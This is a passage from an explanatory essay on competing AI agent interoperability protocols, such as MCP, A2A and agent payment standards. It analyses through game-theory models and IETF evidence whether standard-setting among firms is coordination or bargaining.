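# Interoperability standards for AI agents: coordination or bargaining?

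## What AI agent protocols do and who writes them

An AI agent protocol is a published set of rules for how an AI agent exchanges messages with other software. An agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools or contacting other agents. Most of these actions reach a program that a different company wrote and runs, such as an airline's or a bank's booking or account system. Programs from different companies can work together only if they follow the same conventions for phrasing a request, returning an answer and showing who is asking. Engineers call this ability to work together interoperability. AI developers, cloud providers, payment companies and retailers have published more than a dozen agent protocols for this purpose, and several of them do the same job.

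Without a shared protocol, programmers have to connect each pair of programs separately. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, call this an N × M problem because N agents and M tools need N × M adapters, whereas a common protocol needs only one adapter per program, or N + M in all. For 20 agents and 500 tools, the number of adapters falls from 10,000 to 520. Google engineers make the same argument about shopping assistants and shops, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining UCP*. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) likewise gives the saving on custom connections as the reason businesses might want open standards.

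### One trip, five points of agreement

Suppose a woman in Madrid asks her agent to book a flight and three nights in a Lisbon hotel next month for under €700 in total. The agent runs inside a host, the application that runs the model and controls which tools or other agents it may reach. Between her request and the booking, software from separate firms has to be compatible at five points.

The agent begins by checking her calendar and searching a database of flights. Both are tools, and agents usually call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of the flight database sets up a small program, called an MCP server, that lets any host that supports MCP use the database. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares agent protocols with early internet protocols and treats MCP as the most widely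 used agent protocol. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began supporting MCP in March 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new industry body under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at the time. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 "potential" servers two months later, but the two counts seem to use different definitions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, as a break with earlier versions.

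The hotel chain runs its own agent. Our traveller lands after midnight and wants to know whether the hotel will hold the room and, if not, what else it can offer. Settling this may take several messages between the traveller's agent and the hotel's, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is designed for such exchanges. Google launched A2A in April 2025 so that one independent agent could hand a task to another, answer its follow-up questions and collect the result without seeing how the other agent works inside. IBM had released a competing Agent Communication Protocol a month earlier. In June, the Linux Foundation announced that Google had transferred A2A to it (Linux Foundation, 2025), and in August IBM merged its protocol into A2A.

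It is harder to say how many firms use A2A. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five out of 22 AI firms use it. A firm can easily endorse a protocol without using it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to adoption by AI companies. But that figure leaves out other kinds of user. The foundation also reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps.

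The traveller's agent first has to find the hotel's agent. Under A2A, the hotel can publish an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that describes what its agent does and how to reach it. This helps only an agent that already knows which hotel to look up. For wider searches, eleven companies published a draft specification, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* dates to 17 June 2026. Employees of Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, wrote it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* compares ARD to web search. Firms publish descriptions of their tools and agents, discovery services index them, and an agent that describes its task in ordinary language gets back a ranked list of candidates.

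The hotel will then want to know whom the agent acts for and what she has allowed it to do. Most of the work on this starts from OAuth, a web standard through which a user gives one program limited access to an account held with another firm. In October 2026 Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Meta announced a Personal Agent Protocol built on OAuth, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among their partners. In the hotel example on the protocol's website, any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations once the user has signed in, and it may book with her approval. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, points out that Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival scheme, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the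 FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in standards, formed a working group in April 2026 on how people can safely delegate actions to agents.

Payment is the most crowded point. 황승익 (Hwang Seung-ik), the security chief of the Korean firm IoTrust, sorts the protocols by the job each one does. According to 황 (2026), in *에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다* (roughly, "In the age of agents that pay, standards decide the contest"), there are three such jobs:

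- Taking the order through checkout. OpenAI and Stripe sponsor the Agentic Commerce Protocol for this, and Google, with Shopify, sponsors the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).
- Proving that the customer authorised the payment. This is the job of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which rests on digital signatures.
- Moving the money. Here x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, competes with MPP, from Stripe and a company called Tempo.

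Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. In the same announcement, Google introduced payments with no human present, so our traveller could tell her agent to book overnight if the price drops below her limit. The FIDO Alliance intends to develop AP2 further in its payments working group, alongside a Mastercard framework for recording what a user authorised.

Much of this is at an early stage. Rijo reported in September 2026 that 26 sites had adopted UCP. x402 has far more traffic, with about 75 million payments in the 30 days before its foundation launched in July. Those payments totaled about $24 million, an average of 32 cents each, which suggests that software is using x402 to buy small services and not yet larger purchases such as hotel rooms.

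Shared names add to the confusion. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists three unrelated protocols called "ACP": IBM's, the commerce protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and one that connects coding agents to programmers' editors.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, argue that these protocols mostly fit together. In their example, a restaurant's agent checks the restaurant's stock through MCP, asks suppliers for quotes through A2A, checks out with UCP and proves its authority to pay with AP2. Jones is a vice-president of the foundation that hosts two of the four, but Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reach the same view and describe a layered stack in which each protocol covers a different boundary. This seems right for protocols in different layers, such as MCP and AP2, but less so within a layer, where a shop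 may have to choose between two checkout protocols or support both. 황 sees the competition there, over which protocol becomes the default for each job.

### Network effects and kinds of standard

A firm choosing a protocol has to consider what other firms will choose because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, agent protocols have network effects, so each adopter benefits more as others adopt. In the simplest version, each of *n* adopters gains an amount *c* from every other adopter it can reach, so the total benefit is *c* × *n* × (*n* − 1). If the same firms split evenly between two incompatible protocols, each can reach only about half as many partners, and the total falls by roughly half. Warnings about fragmentation are based on this loss. Network effects also mean that an early lead can be enough to attract the next adopter, whatever the protocol's technical merits.

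Agent protocols can spread very fast. MCP reached roughly 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after launch, while Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the internet took around two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. They caution that the early internet was a closed, publicly funded research network, so the comparison somewhat overstates MCP's relative speed.

Firms often agree common technical standards in a standard-setting organisation (SSO), where companies and other participants usually decide by consensus. The word "standard" covers several things, which Bucknall and colleagues distinguish using a borrowed classification. A formal standard comes from an officially recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A consortium specification comes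 from an industry-led body without such recognition. They put the Agentic AI Foundation in this group, along with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's protocols. A single company may also write and promote its own specification, as Anthropic did with MCP.

A de facto standard is one that most people use, whoever wrote it. MCP was one company's project in November 2024. Within about a year it had become the usual way to connect tools, and it then moved to a consortium. None of the new protocols in the Lisbon trip is a formal standard. The ITU has started work on agents, and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology has an agent standards initiative, which has so far produced a concept paper on identity and a request for comments on security. The formal bodies may or may not catch up. In the 1980s the European Community and large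 vendors such as IBM backed ISO's networking protocols, but these lost to TCP/IP, which researchers and universities were already using.

No law requires anyone to adopt these protocols, and developers can depart from the published text. But Bucknall and colleagues argue that the people who control a widely used specification have considerable power over everyone who builds on it, even without formal authority.

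### Timeline

The Agentic AI Foundation had grown to 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The main steps up to then were:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | Bucknall and colleagues |
| March 2025 | IBM releases its Agent Communication Protocol; OpenAI adopts MCP | Bucknall and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A | Agentic AI Foundation |
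| 23 June 2025 | The Linux Foundation takes over A2A | Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | IBM's protocol merges into A2A | Agentic AI Foundation |
| 9 December 2025 | The Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its first projects | Agentic AI Foundation |
| January 2026 | Google and Shopify publish UCP | 황 |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0, its first stable specification | Agentic AI Foundation |
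| 28 April 2026 | The FIDO Alliance announces its agent work, with AP2 as a starting point | PYMNTS |
| 17 June 2026 | Eleven companies publish the ARD draft | Search Engine Journal |
| 14 July 2026 | The x402 foundation launches with 40 members | 황 |
| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves into the Agentic AI Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
| 6 October 2026 | News of the Personal Agent Protocol from Sierra and Meta | Dina |

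This work has continued. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival AI companies were working together on protocols to let agents communicate. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that the three companies have formed a consortium.

### Any common rule, or a particular one?

The sponsors tend to describe fragmentation as a problem that everyone shares. On the AP2 website, they warn that fragmented payment protocols would leave users with agents that work in only some shops, merchants with high integration costs, and the payments industry with too little common data to fight fraud. By that reasoning, any common protocol is better than none. Other observers see organisations competing for position. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that there was "a land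 grab" of organisations trying to stake a claim with some protocol. The subtitle of Edwards's *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026) contains the same phrase, though Edwards runs two identity companies and so has a stake of his own.

Each account could be true of a different part of the trip. The Lisbon hotel doesn't care which web address agents check for its Agent Card, as long as they all check the same one, but it has good reason to care which discovery service ranks it against the hotel across the street. "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set," Microsoft acknowledged when it announced ARD.

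Payment firms also appear to think the choice matters. 황 notes that credit cards made up 75% of the volume that Korean payment processors handled last year, and that the processors' role becomes less secure if agents can pay sellers directly over a new system. Three Korean payment companies have joined the x402 foundation, and 황 argues that a firm that joins while a standard is still under discussion has more bargaining power than one that follows later. A firm would have little use for that power if it did not care about the outcome. We therefore need to ask, for each of the five points, whether it matters only that a common rule exists or also which rule it is.

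## Coordination and bargaining: how to tell them apart

Economists study this question with a small game. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses a version with two firms, each with its own design for a standard. In the Lisbon trip, the designs could be rival checkout protocols.

Each firm gets *C*, the value of being compatible, if both build the same design, and *B*, the disagreement payoff, if they don't. *C* is larger than *B*, so both prefer to agree. The firm whose design becomes the common standard also gets a private benefit, *D*. In each cell below, Firm 1's payoff comes first.

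| | Firm 2 adopts Firm 1's design | Firm 2 keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps its own** | *C* + *D*, *C* | *B*, *B* |
| **Firm 1 adopts Firm 2's design** | *B*, *B* | *C*, *C* + *D* |

The game has two stable outcomes: both firms build Firm 1's design, or both build Firm 2's. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. A firm that left a common standard would reduce its payoff from at least *C* to *B*.

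When *D* is close to zero, the firms hardly care which standard they adopt. This is a pure coordination problem, and Farrell and Simcoe expect that a meeting, or an agreement to follow one firm's lead, would solve it. When *D* is large, each firm still prefers the other's standard to none, but it will push hard for its own. This game is traditionally called the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses a newer name, "Bach or Stravinsky".

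### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Suppose *C* is 10 and *B* is 6, in millions of euros a year. The disagreement point, where each firm gets 6, lies inside the frontier because either common standard would make both firms better off.

If *D* is zero, both standards give each firm 10. The frontier is then a single point, and the firms have nothing left to argue about once they reach it. If *D* is 6, one standard gives 16 to Firm 1 and 10 to Firm 2, and the other does the reverse. Both outcomes are on the frontier, and moving between them takes 6 from one firm and gives it to the other. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states' disputes over global communications were mainly about which point on the frontier to choose.

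Firms can also reach points in between through a side payment, a concession in money, design or position that one party makes in return for another's agreement. If Firm 1's design wins and it pays 3 million to Firm 2, each ends up with 13 million.

Splitting the difference in the design itself may be harder. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) studies this problem in international agreements, where national standards often differ so systematically that a simple blend won't work. States then either put great resources into bargaining or settle for a watered-down standard. Tossing a coin would be better. In our example, it would give each firm 13 on average, but it works only if both sides believe the loser will accept the result.

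### What happens when neither firm gives way

If each firm has to choose without knowing what the other will do, the game has a third equilibrium, in which both firms choose at random. The randomness represents each firm's uncertainty about whether the other will concede, not how real firms make decisions.

Let *q* be the probability that a firm holds out for its own design. The firms are in the same position, so *q* is the same for both. Firm 1 compares two expected payoffs:

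- If it holds out, it gets *C* + *D* when Firm 2 concedes and *B* when Firm 2 also holds out. On average that is (1 − *q*)(*C* + *D*) + *qB*.
- If it concedes, it gets *C* when Firm 2 holds out. When Firm 2 concedes too, they have swapped designs and still don't match, so it gets *B*. On average that is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*B*.

Firm 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives *q* = (*C* − *B* + *D*) / (2(*C* − *B*) + *D*). The designs match when exactly one firm concedes, which happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Each firm's expected payoff is *B* + *q*(*C* − *B*).

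| With *C* = 10 and *B* = 6 | *D* = 1 | *D* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm holds out | 5/9, or 56% | 10/14, or 71% |
| Chance that the designs match | 40/81, or 49% | 20/49, or 41% |
| Expected payoff for each firm | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Payoff for a firm that accepts the other's standard | 10 | 10 |
| Combined loss compared with agreement | 4.6 | 8.3 |

The expected payoff rises with *D* because the winner gets more, even though the firms match less often. But it never reaches 10, because *q* is always below 1. Both firms therefore do worse than the loser would have done under an agreement. Simcoe and Watson (2019) get the same result in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* with slightly different payoffs.

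These percentages assume that the firms cannot talk, so they understate the difference between the two problems. With *D* at zero, firms choosing blindly would match only half the time, but they could fix that with one email because neither would have a reason to mislead the other. With *D* at 6, a firm has reason to announce that it will never support its rival's protocol, whether or not that is true. Simcoe and Watson accordingly expect talk to be enough when private interests are close to zero, and negotiation to be hard when those interests are large and come from money already spent.

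A large *D* also rewards the firm that moves first. If Firm 1 can commit, perhaps by shipping products and signing up partners, Firm 2's best response is to follow and accept 10, while Firm 1 gets 16. In a pure coordination problem, the first mover gains nothing over the follower. So a race to publish protocols is some evidence that *D* is large, although firms may also publish early because they need something that works.

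### Where the private benefit comes from

Farrell and Simcoe list several sources of *D*. One is the installed base, the users and products already committed to a technology. Converting them costs money, so firms favour standards that preserve what they have built. A market leader also tends to favour designs that make it expensive for customers to leave, while new entrants want switching to be easy.

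Another source is lead time, because the firm whose design wins can start selling while its competitors are still building. Simcoe and Watson describe how makers of Wi-Fi chips sold "pre standard" products while pushing the official standard towards the technology they were already selling.

Patents matter too, because the owner of a patented design can collect licence fees from others instead of paying them. A firm may also own a proprietary complement, a separate product that becomes more valuable if a particular standard wins. In the 1990s, Microsoft added its own extensions to the web standard HTML and to the programming language Java, and tied its browser closely to Windows. Versions of HTML and Java that worked equally well everywhere would have made it easier for customers to do without Windows.

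The last source is the boundary between layers. Standards attract competitors, so a firm usually wants standards for the parts that surround its product but not for the part where it has an advantage. Farrell and Simcoe cite Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several SSOs to keep new standards away from its core technology. This source is easy to miss in agent protocols because a company could give away an entire protocol and still benefit from what it leaves out. The maker of a host, for example, might welcome a common way to connect tools but not a common rule for choosing between them.

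Some of these advantages also raise *B*. A firm with many customers of its own loses less if talks fail. If *B* rises from 6 to 9 in our example, with *C* at 10 and *D* at 6, the chance of a match falls from 41% to 22%.

### When the leading firm prefers incompatibility

In the cases so far, both firms have wanted a common standard. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) points out that firms don't always want one. They can compete to establish a standard, or share one and compete on price and quality. They may disagree about which kind of competition they want, and either side may get its way.

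Suppose Firm 1 is dominant and earns 12 without an agreement, while Firm 2 still earns 6. If *C* is still 10 and *D* is 6, Firm 1 gets 16 when its own design becomes the standard, 12 when there is no standard and 10 when it concedes. It will hold out for its own design whatever Firm 2 does, so Firm 2 follows. Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, call such a firm a "Cheerful Leader" and give IBM's personal computer as a likely example.

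If *D* is only 1, Firm 1 gets 11 from a common standard based on its own design, which is less than the 12 it earns alone, so it would rather have no common standard. Besen and Saloner call this firm a "Reluctant Leader". Their example is Ashton-Tate, a software company that reportedly tried to stop its own dBase language from becoming an industry standard.

No pair of choices is stable in this case, because Firm 2 keeps trying to match Firm 1's choice and Firm 1 keeps trying to choose differently. Simcoe and Watson call this the "pesky little brother" game. In the late 1990s, for example, AOL ran the largest instant-messaging network and had published its messaging protocol, but it blocked the first rivals that tried to connect without its permission.

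An outsider may find it hard to tell a firm that wants incompatibility from one that just prefers its own design. Simcoe and Watson suggest watching what happens when a rival adopts the firm's technology. A firm that just prefers its own design should be pleased, whereas one that wants incompatibility will change the design. This test requires records over time, since both kinds of firm look alike at any single point.

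Besen and Saloner sort standards by how much the parties want any standard and how strongly they prefer a particular one:

| | Strong interest in having any standard | Weak interest in having any standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong preference for one standard** | Conflict: VHS against Betamax | Private goods: Ashton-Tate |
| **Weak preference** | Pure coordination: early car parts | Public goods: timekeeping |

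In the public goods case, everyone would benefit from a standard but nobody would benefit enough to do the work of writing it.

### Why a bargain can look like an engineering debate

In a battle of the sexes, both firms can truthfully say that they want a common standard, since even the loser gets 10 instead of 6. They disagree only about which design to adopt, and each can defend its own on technical grounds. Committee procedure probably encourages technical arguments. Farrell and Simcoe note that most accredited standards bodies require a formal response to any "good faith" objection. An objection that a design is slow fits that procedure more easily than an objection that it would help a competitor.

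According to Besen and Saloner, standards bodies typically describe their work as pure coordination and attribute disagreements to technical judgement. In a disguised bargain, the parties discuss technical merit, but the result also divides money or power between them. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because people who have spent years on a design know its strengths and may sincerely think it is the best one.

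Still, a sincere firm may not persuade the other side. Farrell and Simcoe point out that when performance is hard to measure, firms become more sceptical of anyone with a stake in the answer. Besen and Saloner also expect firms to exaggerate their differences and to insist that they won't follow a rival when they would.

Sometimes the parties don't yet know who would gain. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this uncertainty brings the problem closer to pure coordination for AI developers, because it makes each side's expected gains from the different options more equal. This would be a reason to settle standards early, before preferences harden. Besen and Saloner give the example of which side of the road to drive on, which makes little difference until people own cars built for one side and want to keep driving on it. Swedish voters overwhelmingly rejected a switch from left to right.

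### Signs of a disguised bargain

Outsiders can't observe *D* directly, but they can look at how firms behave. If firms cared only about having a common rule, they should hurry most when the rule is worth most. So a committee that slows down as the commercial stakes grow seems to be bargaining. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence of this from the Internet Engineering Task Force, where delays increased as the internet became commercial.

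But valuable technology may also take longer to evaluate. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, model committee work as an exchange of technical information between rival sponsors, each of which decides when to stop researching and trying to convince the other. Some of the delay could then produce useful knowledge. A fair test would compare proposals of similar technical difficulty but different commercial value.

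Firms may also take a proposal to the body most likely to approve it, which economists call forum shopping. In one model that Farrell and Simcoe describe, sponsors pick the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. The Blu-ray and HD-DVD camps each set up their own forum. In *Standards Wars*, Updegrove (2006) uses "escalations" for behaviour that signals determination without breaking up the standards process, and a threat to take a proposal to another body seems to fit.

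This test can mislead because a firm may have a good reason to leave. Van Wegberg (2003) argues that competition between standards groups can harm compatibility but also helps overcome delaying tactics within a group. Membership lists are even weaker evidence. Stripe and Shopify back both Visa's identity scheme and the one from Sierra and Meta, but they may just be hedging.

Optional features are a third sign. Farrell and Simcoe explain that committees sometimes break a deadlock by adding "vendor specific options", which let firms keep their products different. But options may also exist because users have different needs. Image formats, for example, make different trade-offs between picture quality and file size. I'd put more weight on options that match the sponsors' existing products but not any difference in users' needs. Many standards bodies publish their drafts, so researchers can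 check this.

The most direct evidence of bargaining is a concession in exchange for support. In 1997, US Robotics and a group led by Rockwell were selling incompatible 56K modems. The International Telecommunication Union then produced a standard, V.90, that combined parts of both. Simcoe and Watson report that Rockwell's side accepted a good deal of US Robotics' intellectual property in V.90, and that US Robotics quickly endorsed the standard even though its own modems seemed to be ahead in the market. Firms that cared only about compatibility would not have needed such an exchange.

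Even so, a concession doesn't show how large *D* is, because it may have been made to secure a vote. Besen and Saloner note that when a decision needs unanimous support, any participant can demand a large share of the benefits before agreeing. A firm could do this even if it had no preference between the designs. The absence of visible concessions doesn't prove much either, since firms can make deals in private.

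Finally, a standard may omit the points that matter most. Farrell and Simcoe describe "frameworks" that standardise only the parts of an interface on which the parties can compromise. For example, a discovery protocol might fix the format of every listing but let each service rank the results as it liked. The sponsors may have been unable to agree on ranking, or each may have wanted to control it.

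A standard may leave out a rule for ranking agents because of bargaining, but the omission could also be good engineering, if nobody yet knows the best way to rank them, or a public goods problem, if nobody wanted to do the work. The history of the drafts would help distinguish these explanations. Bargaining is more likely if someone proposed a ranking rule and the sponsors removed it than if nobody raised the subject.

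### Is the bargain large enough to matter?

Even if all these signs are present, there could be little to bargain over. Besen and Saloner think that much standardisation is very close to pure coordination, because the parties' differences are small compared with what they gain from a standard. If *C* is much larger than *D*, firms may haggle but will soon settle, and the public has little reason to worry about who won.

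I think this objection is right about many standards, but it should compare *D* with the gain from agreeing, *C* − *B*. The chance of a match in the random equilibrium depends only on the ratio of *D* to that gain, which was 0.25 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. If *C* were 100, with *B* and *D* both at 6, the ratio would be about 0.06 and the firms would be close to pure coordination. But if *B* were 98, the same *D* would be three times the gain from agreeing. A valuable technology can therefore still produce a serious bargaining problem if the firms would do almost as well without a common standard.

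Telling coordination from bargaining would require estimates of both quantities for each firm. Estimating *C* − *B* would require knowing how many sales a firm loses through incompatibility and how much it costs to support two protocols or translate between them. If translation is cheap, *B* is close to *C*, so firms have less reason to agree, but disagreement also does less harm.

Such estimates are possible, at least in hindsight. Simcoe and Watson discuss Gross's study of the southern US railways, which converted about 13,000 miles of track to a near-uniform width in 1886. Gross estimated that, under competitive pricing, the change would have cut freight prices by 10% and raised traffic by 9% on the routes studied. But prices and total traffic barely changed, presumably because a cartel set the rates. So researchers would have to measure gains to users and gains to firms separately.

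For *D*, they would compare a firm's expected profit under its own design with its expected profit under its rival's. The comparison would include licence fees, the cost of converting existing products, the value of a head start and extra sales of complements. Most of these figures are private, and Farrell and Simcoe found little systematic evidence even for older standards.

The estimates would also need a date, since *D* tends to grow as firms build on a design. The owners of the 10,000 or more MCP servers that existed in December 2025 presumably now prefer standards that keep those servers working, but they had no such preference before MCP came out. For a checkout protocol, it would be most useful to compare what a shop would spend to support a second protocol with what the sponsor of the default protocol earns from the fees, data and customers it brings.

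## Why standards committees stall: the war of attrition and the evidence from the IETF

Private benefits are hard to measure, but a committee's records show how many days passed between a first draft and an agreed standard. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which took 87 months on average to develop a standard in 1991. Such delay may be a sign of a disguised bargain, but we still need to explain why firms that all want a standard would delay it.

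### Committees and markets

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways for two firms to reach a common standard. In a committee, the firms talk before either makes an irreversible choice. In a market, each can commit to its own design at any moment without talking to the other, and their products end up compatible only if one firm commits first and the other follows.

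The market version resembles a game called "grab the dollar", in which a player who grabs alone gets the dollar but both lose if they grab together. Similarly, two firms that launch at the same time are stuck with incompatible products. A committee mostly avoids this because neither firm commits until one gives way. But each would rather the other gave way, so they enter a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out until one concedes, even though waiting hurts them both.

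Committees therefore reach agreement more often than markets, but more slowly. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the committee still does better overall, even after counting the value of speed. It does better still in a hybrid system, where firms negotiate but can walk out and launch on their own. Agent protocols have mostly followed some version of this hybrid, since their sponsors usually publish and ship first and take the protocol to a foundation later.

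The 1988 model implies that when the two firms are in the same position and both know what each design is worth, they learn nothing by waiting and would do better to toss a coin on the first day. A defender of committees would reply that they use the time to find out which design is better. Farrell and Simcoe built their 2009 model to see when that defense holds.

### How long a firm holds out

Two sponsors each bring a proposal to a committee. Each knows the quality of its own proposal, *q*, but not its rival's. They can't pay each other or blend the designs, so the contest ends only when one concedes.

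If the committee adopts a standard of quality *q*, the firm that sponsored it gets *W* × *q* and the other firm gets *L* × *q*, where *W* is the winner's share and *L* is the loser's. The loser still benefits from a good standard, but by less. Neither firm earns anything until they agree, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. At 10% a year, a euro received in a year is worth about 90 cents today.

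The important quantity is the vested interest, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, which is the winner's extra payoff as a proportion of the loser's. If the winner gets double, *v* is 1. In the game from the last section, *v* would be roughly *D*/*C*. When *v* is 0, the sponsors can pick the better proposal by talking, but once *v* is positive, neither can trust the other's claims.

Holding out is a more credible signal of a proposal's quality than talk. A sponsor that wins gets a share of its own proposal's quality, while one that concedes gets a share of its rival's, which doesn't depend on its own. So the firm with the better proposal has more to gain from holding out and does so for longer. When both firms follow the same strategy, the one with the weaker proposal always concedes first.

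To see how long this takes, consider a sponsor deciding whether to wait one more day. Waiting postpones the loser's share it could have had by conceding. It also brings some chance that the rival gives up that day. A rival that gives up at exactly this point must have a proposal of about the same quality, so winning instead of losing is worth (*W* − *L*) × *q*. The sponsor concedes when the cost of another day equals that gain times the chance of getting it. Solving for the concession time gives

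*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × [log *μ* − log *K*(*q*)]

Here *μ* is the average quality of the proposals a sponsor might have had. *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals of quality *q* or better, calculated by multiplying each of those qualities by its probability and adding the results. For the worst possible proposal, *K* equals *μ* and the sponsor concedes at once. As *q* rises, *K* shrinks and the sponsor waits longer before conceding.

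Doubling *v* doubles every concession time, and doubling *r* halves it. Yet Farrell and Simcoe prove that *r* has no effect on how much the firms lose by waiting. More impatient firms concede sooner but lose more from each day of delay, and the two effects cancel exactly.

### Holding out against tossing a coin

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *μ* is 1/2, *K*(*q*) is (1 − *q*²)/2, and the concession time is −(*v*/*r*) × log(1 − *q*²). By the time a sponsor of quality *q* concedes, delay has reduced the value of any standard to a fraction (1 − *q*²)^*v* of its value on the first day.

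In this example, the winner gets twice the loser's share and the discount rate *r* is 10% a year. If the two proposals have qualities of 0.2 and 0.8, the weaker sponsor gives up after about five months, and the delay reduces the standard's value by only 4%. The standard is then worth 0.77 in today's terms, compared with an average of 0.5 from a coin toss. But if the qualities are 0.6 and 0.8, the weaker sponsor holds out for about four and a half years. The better standard is then worth only 0.51, compared with an average of 0.7 from a coin toss. Even the winner would have preferred the coin toss: if the loser's share *L* is 1, the winner gets 1.02 but would have averaged 1.10. The process works worst when both proposals are good, because the firms wait longest when the proposals differ least in quality.

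Let *m* be the quality of the weaker proposal. Across all possible pairs, *m* has probability density 2(1 − *m*), and for a given *m* the better proposal's quality averages (1 + *m*)/2. The product of these two terms and the discount for delay is (1 − *m*²)^(*v*+1). The expected discounted quality of the outcome is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1.

| | *v* | Expected discounted quality | Average wait at *r* = 10% |
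|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gets the same as the loser | 0 | 0.67 | None |
| Winner gets double | 1 | 0.53 | 2.3 years |
| Winner gets triple | 2 | 0.46 | 4.5 years |
| Immediate coin toss | Any | 0.50 | None |

Holding out does better than a coin toss when the winner gets less than about 2.4 times the loser's share, and worse when the winner gets more.

That threshold depends on how quality is distributed among proposals. If a few are far better than the rest, waiting to find one can be worthwhile even when *v* is large. Farrell and Simcoe also show that a neutral participant who breaks the deadlock after a delay can improve on both methods.

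In the model, a firm's patience depends only on the quality of its proposal, and this is probably the model's weakest assumption. A large firm may be able to wait because it loses less without a standard, and the committee will then tend to pick large firms' proposals rather than the best ones. Firms that can sell products in the meantime also have less to lose from waiting than the model assumes. Some committees also never agree on a standard. The IEEE, an engineers' association, disbanded a group working on ultra-wideband wireless after three years, when two camps, each with its own consortium, could not compromise.

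The war-of-attrition model explains why administrative reforms often disappoint. By 1994 the IEC had cut the time for its final approval stages by 60%, but the earlier technical stages took about as long as before. If those stages are a contest of patience, holding more meetings won't shorten them much.

In a second equilibrium, one sponsor never concedes and the other concedes immediately, so there is no delay, however large *v* is. Farrell and Simcoe think this equilibrium may apply when everyone already sees one firm as the natural standard-setter, as they perhaps once saw IBM in computers and AT&T in American telecommunications.

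### Suits and beards at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tests for the predicted link between conflict and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF suits this test because its archives are public and its membership changed quickly. The US government restricted commercial use of the internet before 1991, and the IETF's early members were mainly academics and government researchers. Judging by email addresses, people from private firms made up about 50% of participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. Some brought commercial disputes with them. Microsoft and AOL, for example, sent rival proposals to an instant messaging committee while they were competing for the same market.

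IETF committees, called working groups, do most of their work on email lists. Anyone can submit a draft. Its authors revise it until the group's chair decides there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. A steering group then reviews it. A draft that nobody revises for six months expires.

Simcoe collected all 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. His estimation sample contains the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 were published as non-standards documents, 933 expired, and 62 were still unresolved when he stopped tracking them in 2008. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, and non-standards documents took 595.

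Simcoe measured commercial conflict with what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, he took the organisations that had posted to the working group's email list in the previous year and calculated the share with commercial addresses. He reasoned that private benefits grow as a technology gets closer to market.

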